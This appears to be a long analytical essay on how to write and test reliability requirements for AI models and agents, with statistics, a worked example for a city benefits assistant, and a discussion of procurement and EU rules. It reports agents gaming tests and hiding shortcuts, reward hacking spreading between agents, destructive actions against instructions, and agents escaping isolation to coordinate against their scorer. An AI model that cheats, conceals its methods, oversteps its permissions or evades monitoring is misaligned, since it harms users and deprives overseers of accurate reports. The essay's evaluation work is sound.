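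Whether a defence against adaptive users is worthwhile depends on the harm it prevents. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an adaptive user, and a defence stops 30% of these requests from succeeding but wrongly refuses 1% of everyone else's. In a million requests, it would prevent 30 harmful answers and refuse about 10,000 harmless questions, or 333 for each harmful answer prevented. That would be worthwhile if the harmful answers were usable recipes for a nerve agent, but not if they were insulting poems. A limit on what attackers obtain therefore also needs a limit on the average rate of wrong refusals.

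## Agents whose actions shape their own inputs

Adaptive users make a model's inputs depend on its earlier outputs. An agent's inputs depend on its earlier outputs even when nobody is looking for failures, because each action changes what the agent reads next. An agent that opens the wrong file bases its next command on that file, and anything it deletes is missing during its later steps.

The probability of a whole run, from the request to the last action, has three ingredients:

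P(run) = *D*(task) · Π π(*aₜ* | *hₜ*) · *E*(*oₜ₊₁* | *hₜ*, *aₜ*), multiplied over all steps *t*

Here *hₜ* is everything that has happened up to step *t*, π is the probability that the agent takes action *aₜ*, and *E* is the probability that the environment returns the result *oₜ₊₁*. The failure rate is the total probability of all runs that fail. A customer can specify *D*, the mix of tasks, but nobody can specify the mix of situations without knowing the agent, because π affects every step. A new model will therefore get into situations that the old one never reached.

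A requirement for an agent therefore has to describe an environment as well as a distribution of tasks. The environment includes tools, permissions, data and how other people and programs respond.

A car's actions shape its inputs too. If it brakes late, its next image shows the pedestrian from closer up. Recorded video cannot reproduce this, because it shows only what the camera saw on the path the car took. Engineers therefore test the complete vehicle in staged scenarios, on a track or in a simulator, where the view changes with the car's speed and steering. Such tests revealed SMIRK's two collisions. Road testing also lets real traffic respond to the car. It measures the rate of events per mile, as in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, so nobody has to list the situations in advance.

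Both methods also apply to agents, but they are harder to use because an agent can do many more things than steer and change speed. Some agents can even alter the program testing them.

### Steps, tasks and months

A 1% failure rate means something different for a step, a task and a month of work. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 50-step task without an error about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). If it does 20 such tasks a month, about one month in 23,000 will be error-free. For 99% of months to be error-free, the failure rate per step would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

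This calculation assumes that the agent never repairs an error and that errors are independent. The table shows what happens without these assumptions. In every row, 1% of steps go wrong on average, and a task succeeds if no error remains at the end.

| How errors occur | Successful tasks |
|---|---|
| Independently, with no repairs | 61% |
| Independently, and the agent repairs half of them | 78% |
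| Independently, and the agent repairs nine in ten | 95% |
| Only in one task in ten, where 10% of steps go wrong | 90% |
| Only in one task in 100, where every step goes wrong | 99% |
| Never more than one per task | 50% |

Clustered errors were bad for the no-entry sign detector because the system failed only when the detector missed a sign in seven of 12 images. Here a single error ruins a task, so clustering helps, because many of the errors fall on tasks that have already failed. Without repairs, the success rate can be anywhere from 50% to 99%, and the error rate per step does not determine where in that range it falls.

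The error rate per step also depends on which situations the tester uses. Suppose an agent gets 1% of steps wrong when all earlier steps were right, but gets every step wrong after its first error. A tester who uses records of correct work will measure 1%. When the agent works alone, it will get an average of about 11 of its first 50 steps wrong, or 22%. A whole task is therefore a better unit than a step, just as a whole approach to a sign was a better unit than an image.

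Some errors cannot be undone. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite an assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic. It recommends measuring the whole course of a task instead of only the final result, and counting a trial as successful only if the resulting data is correct and there are no side effects.

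Damage can also come to light long after a task has ended, which is a reason to use a month of operation as the unit for serious failures. However, by the zero-failure rule, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of months contain a serious failure takes 299 months without one. Testing would require running one agent for about 25 years, or 299 agents in separate environments for one month.

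### Once in *k* tries, or every time

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight tries, but will succeed in all eight only 43% of the time. Success at least once is the right measure for an attacker, or for a programmer who has good tests and can throw away failed attempts. A company that has an agent pay its suppliers every week needs it to succeed every time. A requirement that does not say which measure it uses could mean either 43% or nearly 100%.

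If an agent always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, both measures are 90%. Such an agent is easier to work with, since the company can find out which tasks it fails and give those to somebody else.

Rabanser and colleagues measure this property separately from accuracy. They define outcome consistency as the average over all tasks of (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. With many runs, the agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores 0.64, and the agent that always fails the same tenth of tasks scores 1. An agent that fails every run also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside a success rate. The score also depends on the number of runs. With five runs per task, the first agent scores 0.71 on average instead of 0.64, and with one run per task every agent scores 1.

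This is one of the paper's 12 metrics, which cover consistency, robustness to small changes, the accuracy of the agent's stated confidence, and safety. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy improved much more. The paper first appeared in February 2026, so newer models may do better.

Their safety score shows how hard it is to put severity into a number:

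safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation

Severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so an agent that breaks a minor rule in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that destroys a database in 1% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues partly avoid the problem by leaving safety out of their overall reliability score and treating it as a separate hard constraint. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) goes further and proposes no overall score. Testers would have to set a minimum acceptable result for each metric before the first run. They would then run each task repeatedly, with more runs where results vary or mistakes are serious.

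### Forecasts with simulated tools

Forecasting is harder for agents than for chatbots. Sheahan and Carroll used the public WildChat conversations to predict misbehaviour in ChatGPT. Their prediction errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories closest to agents' work, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task, than in the other categories.

The direction is plausible because WildChat contains few conversations of this kind, but the size is doubtful. According to the same post, forecasts were off by a factor of 3.6 on average over eight categories, including all six. An error factor can't be below 1, so on that measure the six could have been at most about 4.5 times as far off as the rest. The 37 must come from a different calculation, which the post does not explain. The forecasts were also checked against ChatGPT traffic, which has far fewer agentic conversations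 than OpenAI's coding tool Codex, so this check is weak evidence of how well anyone can predict a coding agent.

Williams and colleagues worked on coding agents directly. To replay a chat, one needs only the text, but a coding agent may call tools hundreds of times, and the results depend on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model loose on the live systems could cause the very damage that the test is meant to predict. They therefore had another model, GPT-5.4, invent the result of each tool call, and gave it four aids:

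- the record of the original run, so that an identical call gets an identical result;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can run commands;
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results;
- access to network services that allows reading but not writing.

Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 runs by OpenAI's own employees. To measure realism, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same work and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

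That is a large improvement, though GPT-5.4 was both simulator and judge and may miss flaws that it cannot avoid producing. A simulated result can also look realistic and be wrong. If the simulator reports that a test passed when it would have failed, the agent takes a different next step, and the rest of the run follows from an event that would not have happened. Such errors are most likely when a new model departs from the original run, because the record of that run is then least useful.

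The rates of misbehaviour are better evidence. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own earlier work with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates similar to the real ones. This shows that the simulator works for a model whose behaviour has already been recorded. Williams and colleagues also give forecasts for GPT-5.5, but no outcomes to compare them with.

### What 25 scenarios can show

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, has the widest published comparison of how often agents cheat, covering 20 models. Rates range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the tracker has 25 scenarios across 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using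 and did not report it.

Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios, since cheating every time in 15 would give an average of only 60%. The averages do not show which scenarios it cheated in.

The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences are less certain. Claude Opus 5.5's rate is 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may or may not be better than Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0%.

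More runs of the same scenarios would narrow such an interval but would provide no information about a 26th scenario. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the 25 scenarios to find cheating. Even if they had drawn them at random from a larger set, a model that never cheated in any of them could still cheat in up to 11% of that set, by the zero-failure rule. If scenarios in the same environment give similar results, the effective sample size is closer to 11, the number of environments, and the limit rises to 24%. The rates can be used to rank models on these tasks and to show that some models cheat readily, but not to estimate how often an agent will cheat in an office.

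*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives AISI's figures for cybersecurity tasks, where five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. These models were mostly older than those at the top of Gray Swan's list, so it is unclear how much of the difference in cheating rates comes from the tasks.

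A rate also depends on how clearly the task forbids the shortcut. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told GPT-6 Astra that it was being evaluated on "your ability to play chess". The model used a chess program in all 20 attempts and never disclosed this. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what the model can work out for itself, and the model used the program in none of five attempts. Five attempts are few, but the change is too large to be luck. Whether the first 20 attempts count as cheating depends on whether a model trained to use tools may regard them as part of its ability, but its failure to disclose the program is harder to excuse.

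### Calculating a workflow's reliability from its parts

Developers often divide a task among several agents, and would like to calculate the reliability of the whole from separate tests. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, propose a method and try it on a program that extracts hazard statements from official web pages about chemicals. Three models read the same page, and a majority vote decides which statements to keep. The calculation has four steps:

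1. Divide the substances into kinds and give each kind a weight. Here 20% have one hazard statement and 80% have several.
2. Test each model separately and calculate a range for its failure probability on each kind. The range covers different reasonable assumptions about the model before the test.
3. Combine the models according to the logic of the workflow.
4. Average over the kinds of substance, using the weights.

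For a majority vote, step 3 is

workflow failure rate = *v* + (1 − *v*) · Φ

where *v* is the probability that the voting program itself fails and Φ is the probability that at least two models fail. No number of extra models can push the result below *v*.

On substances with several statements, GPT-5-mini failed in none of 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 7 of 69, and the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 30 of 70. The vote should therefore fail mainly when the two weaker models fail together, which would happen in 10.1% × 42.9% = 4.3% of cases if their failures were independent. Over both kinds of substance, the method gives a failure rate of 3.6% to 6.2% for the vote and 0.05% to 3.6% for GPT-5-mini alone. A developer who can tell which model is best would do better to use only that model.

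Tunctürk and colleagues chose the weights themselves, and also let the share of single-statement substances vary between 5% and 35%. This widened the range for the vote from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points, so uncertainty about use mattered less than uncertainty about the models.

The bigger weakness is the sample of nine substances, each tested ten times per model. All of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of runs, the ranges widened to 4.8% to 40.7% for the vote and 0.4% to 33.5% for GPT-5-mini, so the results do not clearly distinguish the two. The actual vote went wrong only once, when a call to Gemini failed and one of the two remaining models, which had to agree, omitted a statement. The calculation did not include that possibility.

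### Agents that copy one another

The three models in that program never see each other's answers, but agents that share a record of their work do, so each agent is part of the others' environment.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each included a wrong test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to stop and explain if a task was impossible. In the main experiments, which used GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record, 94% cheated once they had seen a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

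Multiplying individual rates greatly underestimates how often all the agents cheat when they copy one another. If four agents each cheated independently in 7% of tasks, all four would cheat in about one task in 42,000. But if each has a 7% chance of cheating in the first round, and each of the others has a 94% chance of copying any cheating it sees, all four will have cheated by the second round in about 21% of tasks. A buyer who tested the model alone would have measured a 7% rate and approved it under a 10% ceiling.

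Vaid varied the label to find out why the cheat spreads. Agents copied an accepted cheat 96% of the time, and 68% of the time when they were also told that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one still cheated. Permission seems to be part of the explanation. The record also gave agents working code for a test that code that didn't cheat could not pass.

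In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Over four rounds, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30%. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that had already been accepted. Vaid therefore suggests that a system should accept work only after it has passed hidden tests.

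These rates do not apply to all agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. None of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem Vaid gave the networks, although a planted cheater was also present. The tasks were also impossible by design, and most real ones are not. But because the rate can go from 7% to 94% in one setting and stay at zero in another, it has to be measured with the team, shared record and kind of task that the agents will actually have.

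Keeping agents apart would make separate tests more informative, if the separation holds. Faisal describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the program that scored them.

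## Requirements written for one deployment

An agent's team can affect how often it cheats as much as the model does, and a requirement that covers only the model misses this effect. Some safety engineers therefore want requirements to apply to a deployment, meaning a model with its instructions, tools, users and purpose in one setting.

### Describing where the model will work

Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risks of a general-purpose model as such, because it has too many possible applications. Khlaaf's solution is to write an operational design domain (ODD) for each application, as car makers do for a driving system. It has five categories:

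- the application, such as health, law or journalism;
- the people involved, including users, people whose data the system processes and people who check its output;
- the "vector", the part of the system through which harm can arise, such as the training data or the interface;
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability and language;
- assets, such as data, computers and money.

Assessors go through the combinations and list the hazards. They rate each hazard by severity and probability, add safeguards, and repeat the rating until the remaining risk is acceptable. In one example, a skin cancer classifier was trained on too few images of people with darker skin, so it may miss their cancers. Khlaaf rates this hazard as critical and probable.

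Khlaaf compares the approach with aviation, where authorities approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for "generic" vehicles. The comparison supports assessing models by application, but not necessarily fully assessing every deployment. A type certificate covers all aircraft built to the same design, whichever airline flies them. Similarly, one assessment might cover a language-model benefits assistant that 50 cities use, with each city checking only what differs locally.

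Like a car's ODD, Khlaaf's categories come without weights, so the method identifies what to limit but not how to measure it.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, apply the same idea to single components. A backup system that brakes when its radar detects an obstacle works well in dense traffic, but on a fast road a car needs to detect obstacles further ahead and slow down earlier. They suggest giving a car several simple backup systems, each with its own "micro-ODD", and a detector that recognises the current conditions and selects the right one. The detector must itself be reliable, which they think is feasible because its task seems fairly simple.

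In a benefits assistant, for example, one such component could be a short program that compares every sum of money in a reply with the city's official table. It would work only on replies that contain sums, but those are easy to recognise, and ordinary software methods can establish that the program is correct for them.

Bloomfield and Rushby also give a reason statistical testing suits deployments better than models. Engineers can anticipate the hazards of a system with a specific function, and many such systems need only modest reliability because their failures don't immediately threaten lives. Statistically valid tests may then be enough, if their assumptions hold. They add that typical AI benchmarks do not meet this standard.

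### Weighting the requests

A failure rate also requires weights for the different kinds of request. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, build these weights into a statistical model called HIP-LLM. It divides requests into domains, such as coding, and each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python and data science. Testers record how many tasks the language model gets right in each subdomain. The calculation then works upwards:

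domain success rate = Σ (subdomain's weight · subdomain's success rate)

overall success rate = Σ (domain's weight · domain's success rate)

P(no failure in the next *n* tasks) = (overall success rate)ⁿ

The weights are the operational profile. The last line converts a failure rate into a figure that a user can plan with. For example, if 0.3% of tasks fail, the chance of getting through 100 tasks without a failure is 74%.

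HIP-LLM also allows for uncertainty about what to believe before testing. It uses a range of starting assumptions and reports the range of results. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads three times in ten. With the starting assumptions they list, the expected probability of heads is between 0.29 and 0.43. (Their own table gives a narrower range, 0.31 to 0.38, which doesn't match those assumptions.)

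A model's overall success rate can depend heavily on the mix of tasks it is given. In a test of four language models on two coding benchmarks and two reading comprehension benchmarks, GPT-4o solved about 45% of the coding tasks and 73% of the reading tasks, counting the two benchmarks in each domain equally. Its overall success rate is therefore about 47% for a user whose requests are nine tenths coding and one tenth reading, and about 70% for a user with the reverse mix.

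Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues simulated the profiles by weighting each benchmark in proportion to its number of questions, so none of these weights came from real users. They explicitly do not recommend such weights for real deployments, and they treat estimating a real profile as a separate problem. HIP-LLM also assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, which excludes agents and long conversations.

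HIP-LLM also assumes that subdomains of the same domain resemble each other, so results in one influence the estimates for the others. This assumption needs care when the subdomains are languages. Suppose that earlier results suggest a failure rate of 2% and carry as much weight as 100 tests. If the assistant then fails 5 of 50 requests in Spanish, the combined estimate for Spanish is (2 + 5)/(100 + 50), or 4.7%, less than half the observed 10%. HIP-LLM estimates from the data how strongly to combine results, but two languages provide little information about how much languages differ. A requirement meant to protect the smaller group should specify a separate test for it.

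### A requirement for a benefits assistant

Suppose a city wants an assistant that answers residents' questions about benefits in English and Spanish. It expects 5,000 requests a month, 10% of them about other topics. The requirement might read as follows.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| System | One version of a model, with the city's instructions and a search tool for its benefit rules. The assistant cannot open residents' files or submit forms. |
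| Purpose | To explain housing, childcare and heating benefits and help residents apply. The assistant does not judge whether a particular person qualifies. |
| Permitted requests | Rules and amounts, documents and deadlines, or help with forms, in either language. This makes six cells. |
| Conduct outside them | Name the right office and say nothing more on the subject. At most 5% of outside requests in each language may get an answer. |
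| Reference distribution | Requests from a four-month pilot in which staff check each reply before sending it, with at most one request per resident. |
| Severe failures | A resident who mentions being in danger gets no emergency contact. Limit: 1% of such messages in each language. |
| Major failures | An error could cost a resident money. Limit: 2% in each cell, and none on a fixed list of 60 questions about current amounts and deadlines. |
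| Minor failures | A reply is unclear or incomplete, or the assistant refuses a permitted request. Limit: 10% in each cell. |
| Grading | Benefits staff read every test reply, and a second reader checks each reported failure. Readers must catch at least 94 of 100 known errors in each language. |
| Attacks | An outside team makes 29 attempts of up to 50 messages each to obtain content from a list of prohibited kinds. None succeeds. |
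| Sample | In each cell, 600 requests with at most 5 major and 40 minor failures. In each language, 299 danger messages and 59 outside requests, with no failures. |
| Confidence level | 95% for each limit on a failure rate |
| Retesting | After a new model version, changed instructions or changed benefit rules, after any severe failure, when more than 1% of a month's permitted requests are of a kind absent from the pilot, and at least once a year. |

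**Purpose and system.** The city first limits what the assistant can do, then how often it may fail. The assistant cannot open residents' files, so the requirement needs no failure rate for leaks from those files.

**Distribution.** The city can draw its test requests from a pilot, which records what people type to this assistant while staff catch its mistakes. Old telephone enquiries are less suitable because people phrase questions differently for a chatbot. The pilot has to last long enough to collect sufficient requests in the smallest category. If 4% of requests are for help with forms in Spanish, four months will provide about 800, enough to draw 600 after removing repeated requests from the same resident. The supplier must not adjust the assistant to the requests drawn for the test.

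Bloomfield and Rushby suggest estimating tolerable failure rates by comparison with people, but warn that society may tolerate fewer failures from AI. Suppose test calls show that the city's staff make a major error in 4% of answers, and the city sets the assistant's ceiling at half that rate. With 54,000 permitted requests a year, a 2% rate would still mean 1,080 major errors, so the city also promises to accept a late application from anyone the assistant misinformed about the deadline. Only the city can reduce the harm of an error in this way, because the model's developer has no influence over the city's deadlines.

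The ceiling applies to each cell, so the mix of cells no longer matters. Even if the share of Spanish requests doubles, the overall rate cannot exceed 2% as long as every cell meets its limit. The weights matter only within cells, where the random sample reproduces them.

The 60 fixed questions cover errors that repeat. In Khlaaf's severity scale, a consequential error is "major" if it affects a few individuals and "critical" if it affects many. An outdated document could lead the assistant to give everyone the same wrong deadline. A random sample might include only two or three questions about that deadline, so the assistant could get them all wrong and stay within the limit of five failures. The city knows the correct answers to the 60 questions, so it can require the assistant to get all of them right.

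Few requests mention danger. If one in 500 does, the city will receive 120 such messages a year, and a 1% failure rate on them would mean about one severe failure a year. Showing that the rate is no higher than 1% with a random sample of all requests would take about 150,000 tests without a failure, or two and a half years of traffic. Testing danger messages separately would take 299 tests without a failure in each language. Crisis workers would have to write most of the test messages, so the result would depend on how closely those messages resemble real ones. The city should therefore also display emergency numbers permanently on the page.

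**Grading.** If readers made no mistakes, 523 requests per cell would be enough to allow five major failures. The sample of 600 allows for readers who miss one failure in eight. The test with 100 known errors checks that readers miss no more than that, and the errors can come from replies that staff corrected during the pilot. The second reader prevents false reports of major failures. If readers wrongly reported one in 1% of good replies, they would add about six per cell, enough on their own to fail the assistant. After release, a model grader can select replies for staff to read, but the city has to measure the grader's accuracy in both languages.

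Twenty-nine unsuccessful attacks show that this team's methods succeed less than 10% of the time within 50 messages, but the result doesn't apply to other methods. The city can accept such a loose limit because an attacker can obtain only text that other residents never see.

**Sample size.** To have a good chance of passing, an assistant needs a major-error rate well below the 2% limit. If it makes major errors on 0.3% of requests in every cell, it has about a 94% chance of passing in all six. That chance falls to 59% at an error rate of 0.5%, and to less than 1% at an error rate of 1%. A supplier who finds this too strict can pay for a larger sample that allows more failures.

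A 1% trigger for retesting would alert the city to new kinds of request before failures on them alone could use up the 2% allowance, even if the assistant failed on every one.

### Restricting a system to what works

The city also has to decide what happens if one cell fails. It could withdraw the whole assistant, or pass requests in that cell to staff and keep the assistant running for the rest. California's treatment of Waymo's driverless taxis is an example of partial withdrawal.

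On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from freeways, while its cars continued to serve city streets. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Highway 280. The DMV said Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones despite corrective measures.

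Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, although the order covers only California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Before the pause, Waymo allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 service areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Waymo says nobody was hurt and no car crashed in the incidents at the construction site, so they would not have counted as failures under a limit on injuries per mile. The DMV responded to a specific kind of error in a specific setting.

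It also chose a boundary that is easy to enforce. The errors concerned construction zones, but a ban on entering them would have relied on the cars' ability to recognise roadworks, which had just failed. The freeway ban is broader than the problem, since most freeway miles have no roadworks, but a car can comply by using a map.

A chatbot has some boundaries of this kind. Ordinary code can control who signs in, which documents the assistant searches and which tools it can use. Language is fairly easy to detect in a long message, but less so in one that is short or mixes languages. Topic is much harder to detect. For example, "Will claiming childcare support affect my visa?" concerns both a benefit the assistant may discuss and an immigration rule it must not interpret. A resident may also ask about a deadline and a family dispute in the same message.

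How reliably the city's assistant will recognise requests outside its permitted uses depends on how many of them are borderline, so the city cannot rely on a general figure. It has to measure reliability on its own traffic, counting both the outside requests that get through and the permitted ones that are wrongly blocked. For example, a filter might catch 95% of outside requests and wrongly block 2% of permitted ones.

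| Requests in a year | Filter blocks | Filter lets through |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 outside the permitted list | 5,700 | 300 |
| 54,000 permitted | 1,080 | 52,920 |

The filter would turn away 1,080 people with proper questions to stop 5,700 outside requests, so about one refusal in six would be wrong.

Whether 300 missed requests a year are acceptable depends on what they are about. Someone who gets homework help at the city's expense does little harm, but someone who gets wrong immigration advice from an official website may do something irreversible. A filter can easily reach 95% on questions about football and recipes, so the test sample should include plenty of questions close to the boundary, with their results reported separately.

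A restriction can also make it harder to show that a system has improved. According to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), the DMV's order covers both Waymo's permit for driverless testing and its permit to carry passengers. Waymo therefore cannot collect driverless miles on those freeways while the order is in force. The city has an easier option, because staff can go back to checking each draft before sending it if Spanish help with forms fails the test. Those checks would protect residents and produce new data, whereas switching off Spanish would leave the people who get the worst service with none.

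### What purchasing rules and the EU ask for

A requirement for one deployment is useful only if the buyer can test the system again when it changes. US federal purchasing rules have begun to address this. In September 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, issued a contract clause for AI. The clause is a deviation, an exception to existing purchasing rules that agencies can use immediately, and formal rulemaking is still to come (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October and includes changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

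Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, describes the provisions that matter most for testing:

- Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the buyer use the old and new models side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
- The contractor must report a material change that makes the system less accurate or weakens its safeguards within seven days of identifying it.
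- The government may run its own automated benchmarks on the system as deployed and configured for its users.

The last provision comes closest to a requirement for a deployment, because it lets the buyer test the product its staff use and not just the underlying model. But these provisions only secure access to tests, so the buyer still has to decide what to measure and which failure rate is acceptable.

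They also have gaps. The seven days start when the contractor identifies a change, so the buyer may already have been using a worse system for weeks. If another company supplies the model and withdraws it, the contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide access to the successor. Model versions don't last long. Zava notes that on 30 September Anthropic told developers it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later.

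Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and their providers must declare the levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum figure. A declared accuracy of 98% is useful to a buyer only if the provider also describes the test inputs and what counted as a failure. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk.

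Those uses include evaluating whether people are eligible for public benefits. The duty might not apply to an assistant in a European city that only explained the rules, but it probably would apply to one that assessed applications. The purpose stated in the requirement can determine both which law applies and which requests belong in the test.

### Hazards that belong to the model

The main objection to deployment requirements is that some hazards exist whatever a model is used for. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, distinguish "downstream" safety, which engineers assess in a context of use, from "upstream" safety, which concerns the model itself. Their upstream examples include a model evading human control, helping someone build a biological weapon, or having its weights (the numbers that training produces) stolen. The city's six cells and 3,600 test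 requests do not measure any of these hazards.

McDermid and colleagues compare such hazards to an aircraft engine that bursts. The fragments can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. Aviation engineers call this a "particular risk" and analyse it separately from ordinary component failures. For general-purpose AI, McDermid and colleagues imagine the booking systems for every form of transport failing in the same way at the same time.

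Limits on individual deployments don't control such combined effects. The city accepts about one severe failure a year. If 10,000 organisations each use the same model and meet the same limit, together they can have about 12,000 a year. Because they share the model, a faulty update could cause many of these failures in the same week and overwhelm the emergency services that each organisation relies on as backup.

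This objection is convincing, but it does not show that a general failure rate for the model would help. McDermid and colleagues still strongly defend assessing systems in context. They point out that attackers can get past some models' safeguards in tens of percent of attempts, while safety engineers may require failures to be rarer than one in a million operations or hours. They add that whether this is unacceptable depends on the use. They also report that a component is hard to analyse without knowing its use. One of them advised on an electric motor that a car maker might fit to each wheel, to the rear axle and front wheels, or only at the back. Covering all three arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual design.

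They propose that existing regulators assess AI within their own fields, such as shipping, while national AI regulators deal with direct uses of general-purpose models and with risks that cut across fields. Developers would tell the people who assess deployments how a model tends to fail.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) builds this division into a safety case, a written argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific environment. One module covers the general-purpose model, including its dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Others cover the system around it and the ethical trade-offs. For the city's deployment, the developer would supply the first module and the city would write the rest, including the table above.

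The modules are not fully independent, because the developer may have tested its safeguards without the city's search tool or with standing instructions that the city then replaces. The city therefore has to check that the developer's evidence still applies to its configuration.

### The cost of a separate case for every deployment

The city's test produces 4,316 replies that people have to read, not counting the fixed questions and the attacks. At five minutes per reply, reading them takes about 360 hours. If readers cost $60 an hour, the city pays about $21,600 each time it runs the full test.

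That is affordable for a typical government purchase. The median value of more than 600 state AI contracts was about $1 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), and one full test would cost about 2% of that. Time may be a bigger problem. The 360 hours of reading would require three full-time readers to meet the GSA clause's 30-day window, and five to meet the 15-day window for a minor version. The city could save time by testing the cells with the highest error rates first, since an update that fails there needs no further tests.

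Shared purchasing could reduce the work. US states already let other governments adopt contracts that one state has negotiated. The Federation warns that this can tie many governments to the same poor terms. Its analysis of AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah suggests that such terms are common: 77% of provisions were boilerplate, and only 2.4% addressed fairness and accountability.

Requirements like the city's can be only partly shared. Fifty cities could use the same failure classes, grading instructions and danger messages. They could not simply copy one another's test results, because benefit rules differ and a correct answer in one city may be wrong in another. Each city would also have to draw test requests from its own residents. It would be sensible to test the shared parts thoroughly once and have each city test the local parts itself.

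Safety cases can also turn into a bureaucratic exercise, as a review found after the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, acknowledge this risk and note that critics see little robust evidence that they work as a form of regulation. A requirement with countable failures is somewhat harder to satisfy on paper alone, because somebody has to read the replies and report how many were wrong.

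McDermid and colleagues consider traditional manual safety analysis intractable at the scale of general-purpose AI, and call for tools to automate it. They are right if every small use needs an analysis like the city's, but the effort can vary with the possible harm. A village library whose chatbot only recommends books might accept a bad recommendation in 5% of cases. It could confirm that limit by testing 59 requests and finding no bad recommendations, which one librarian could do in a day.
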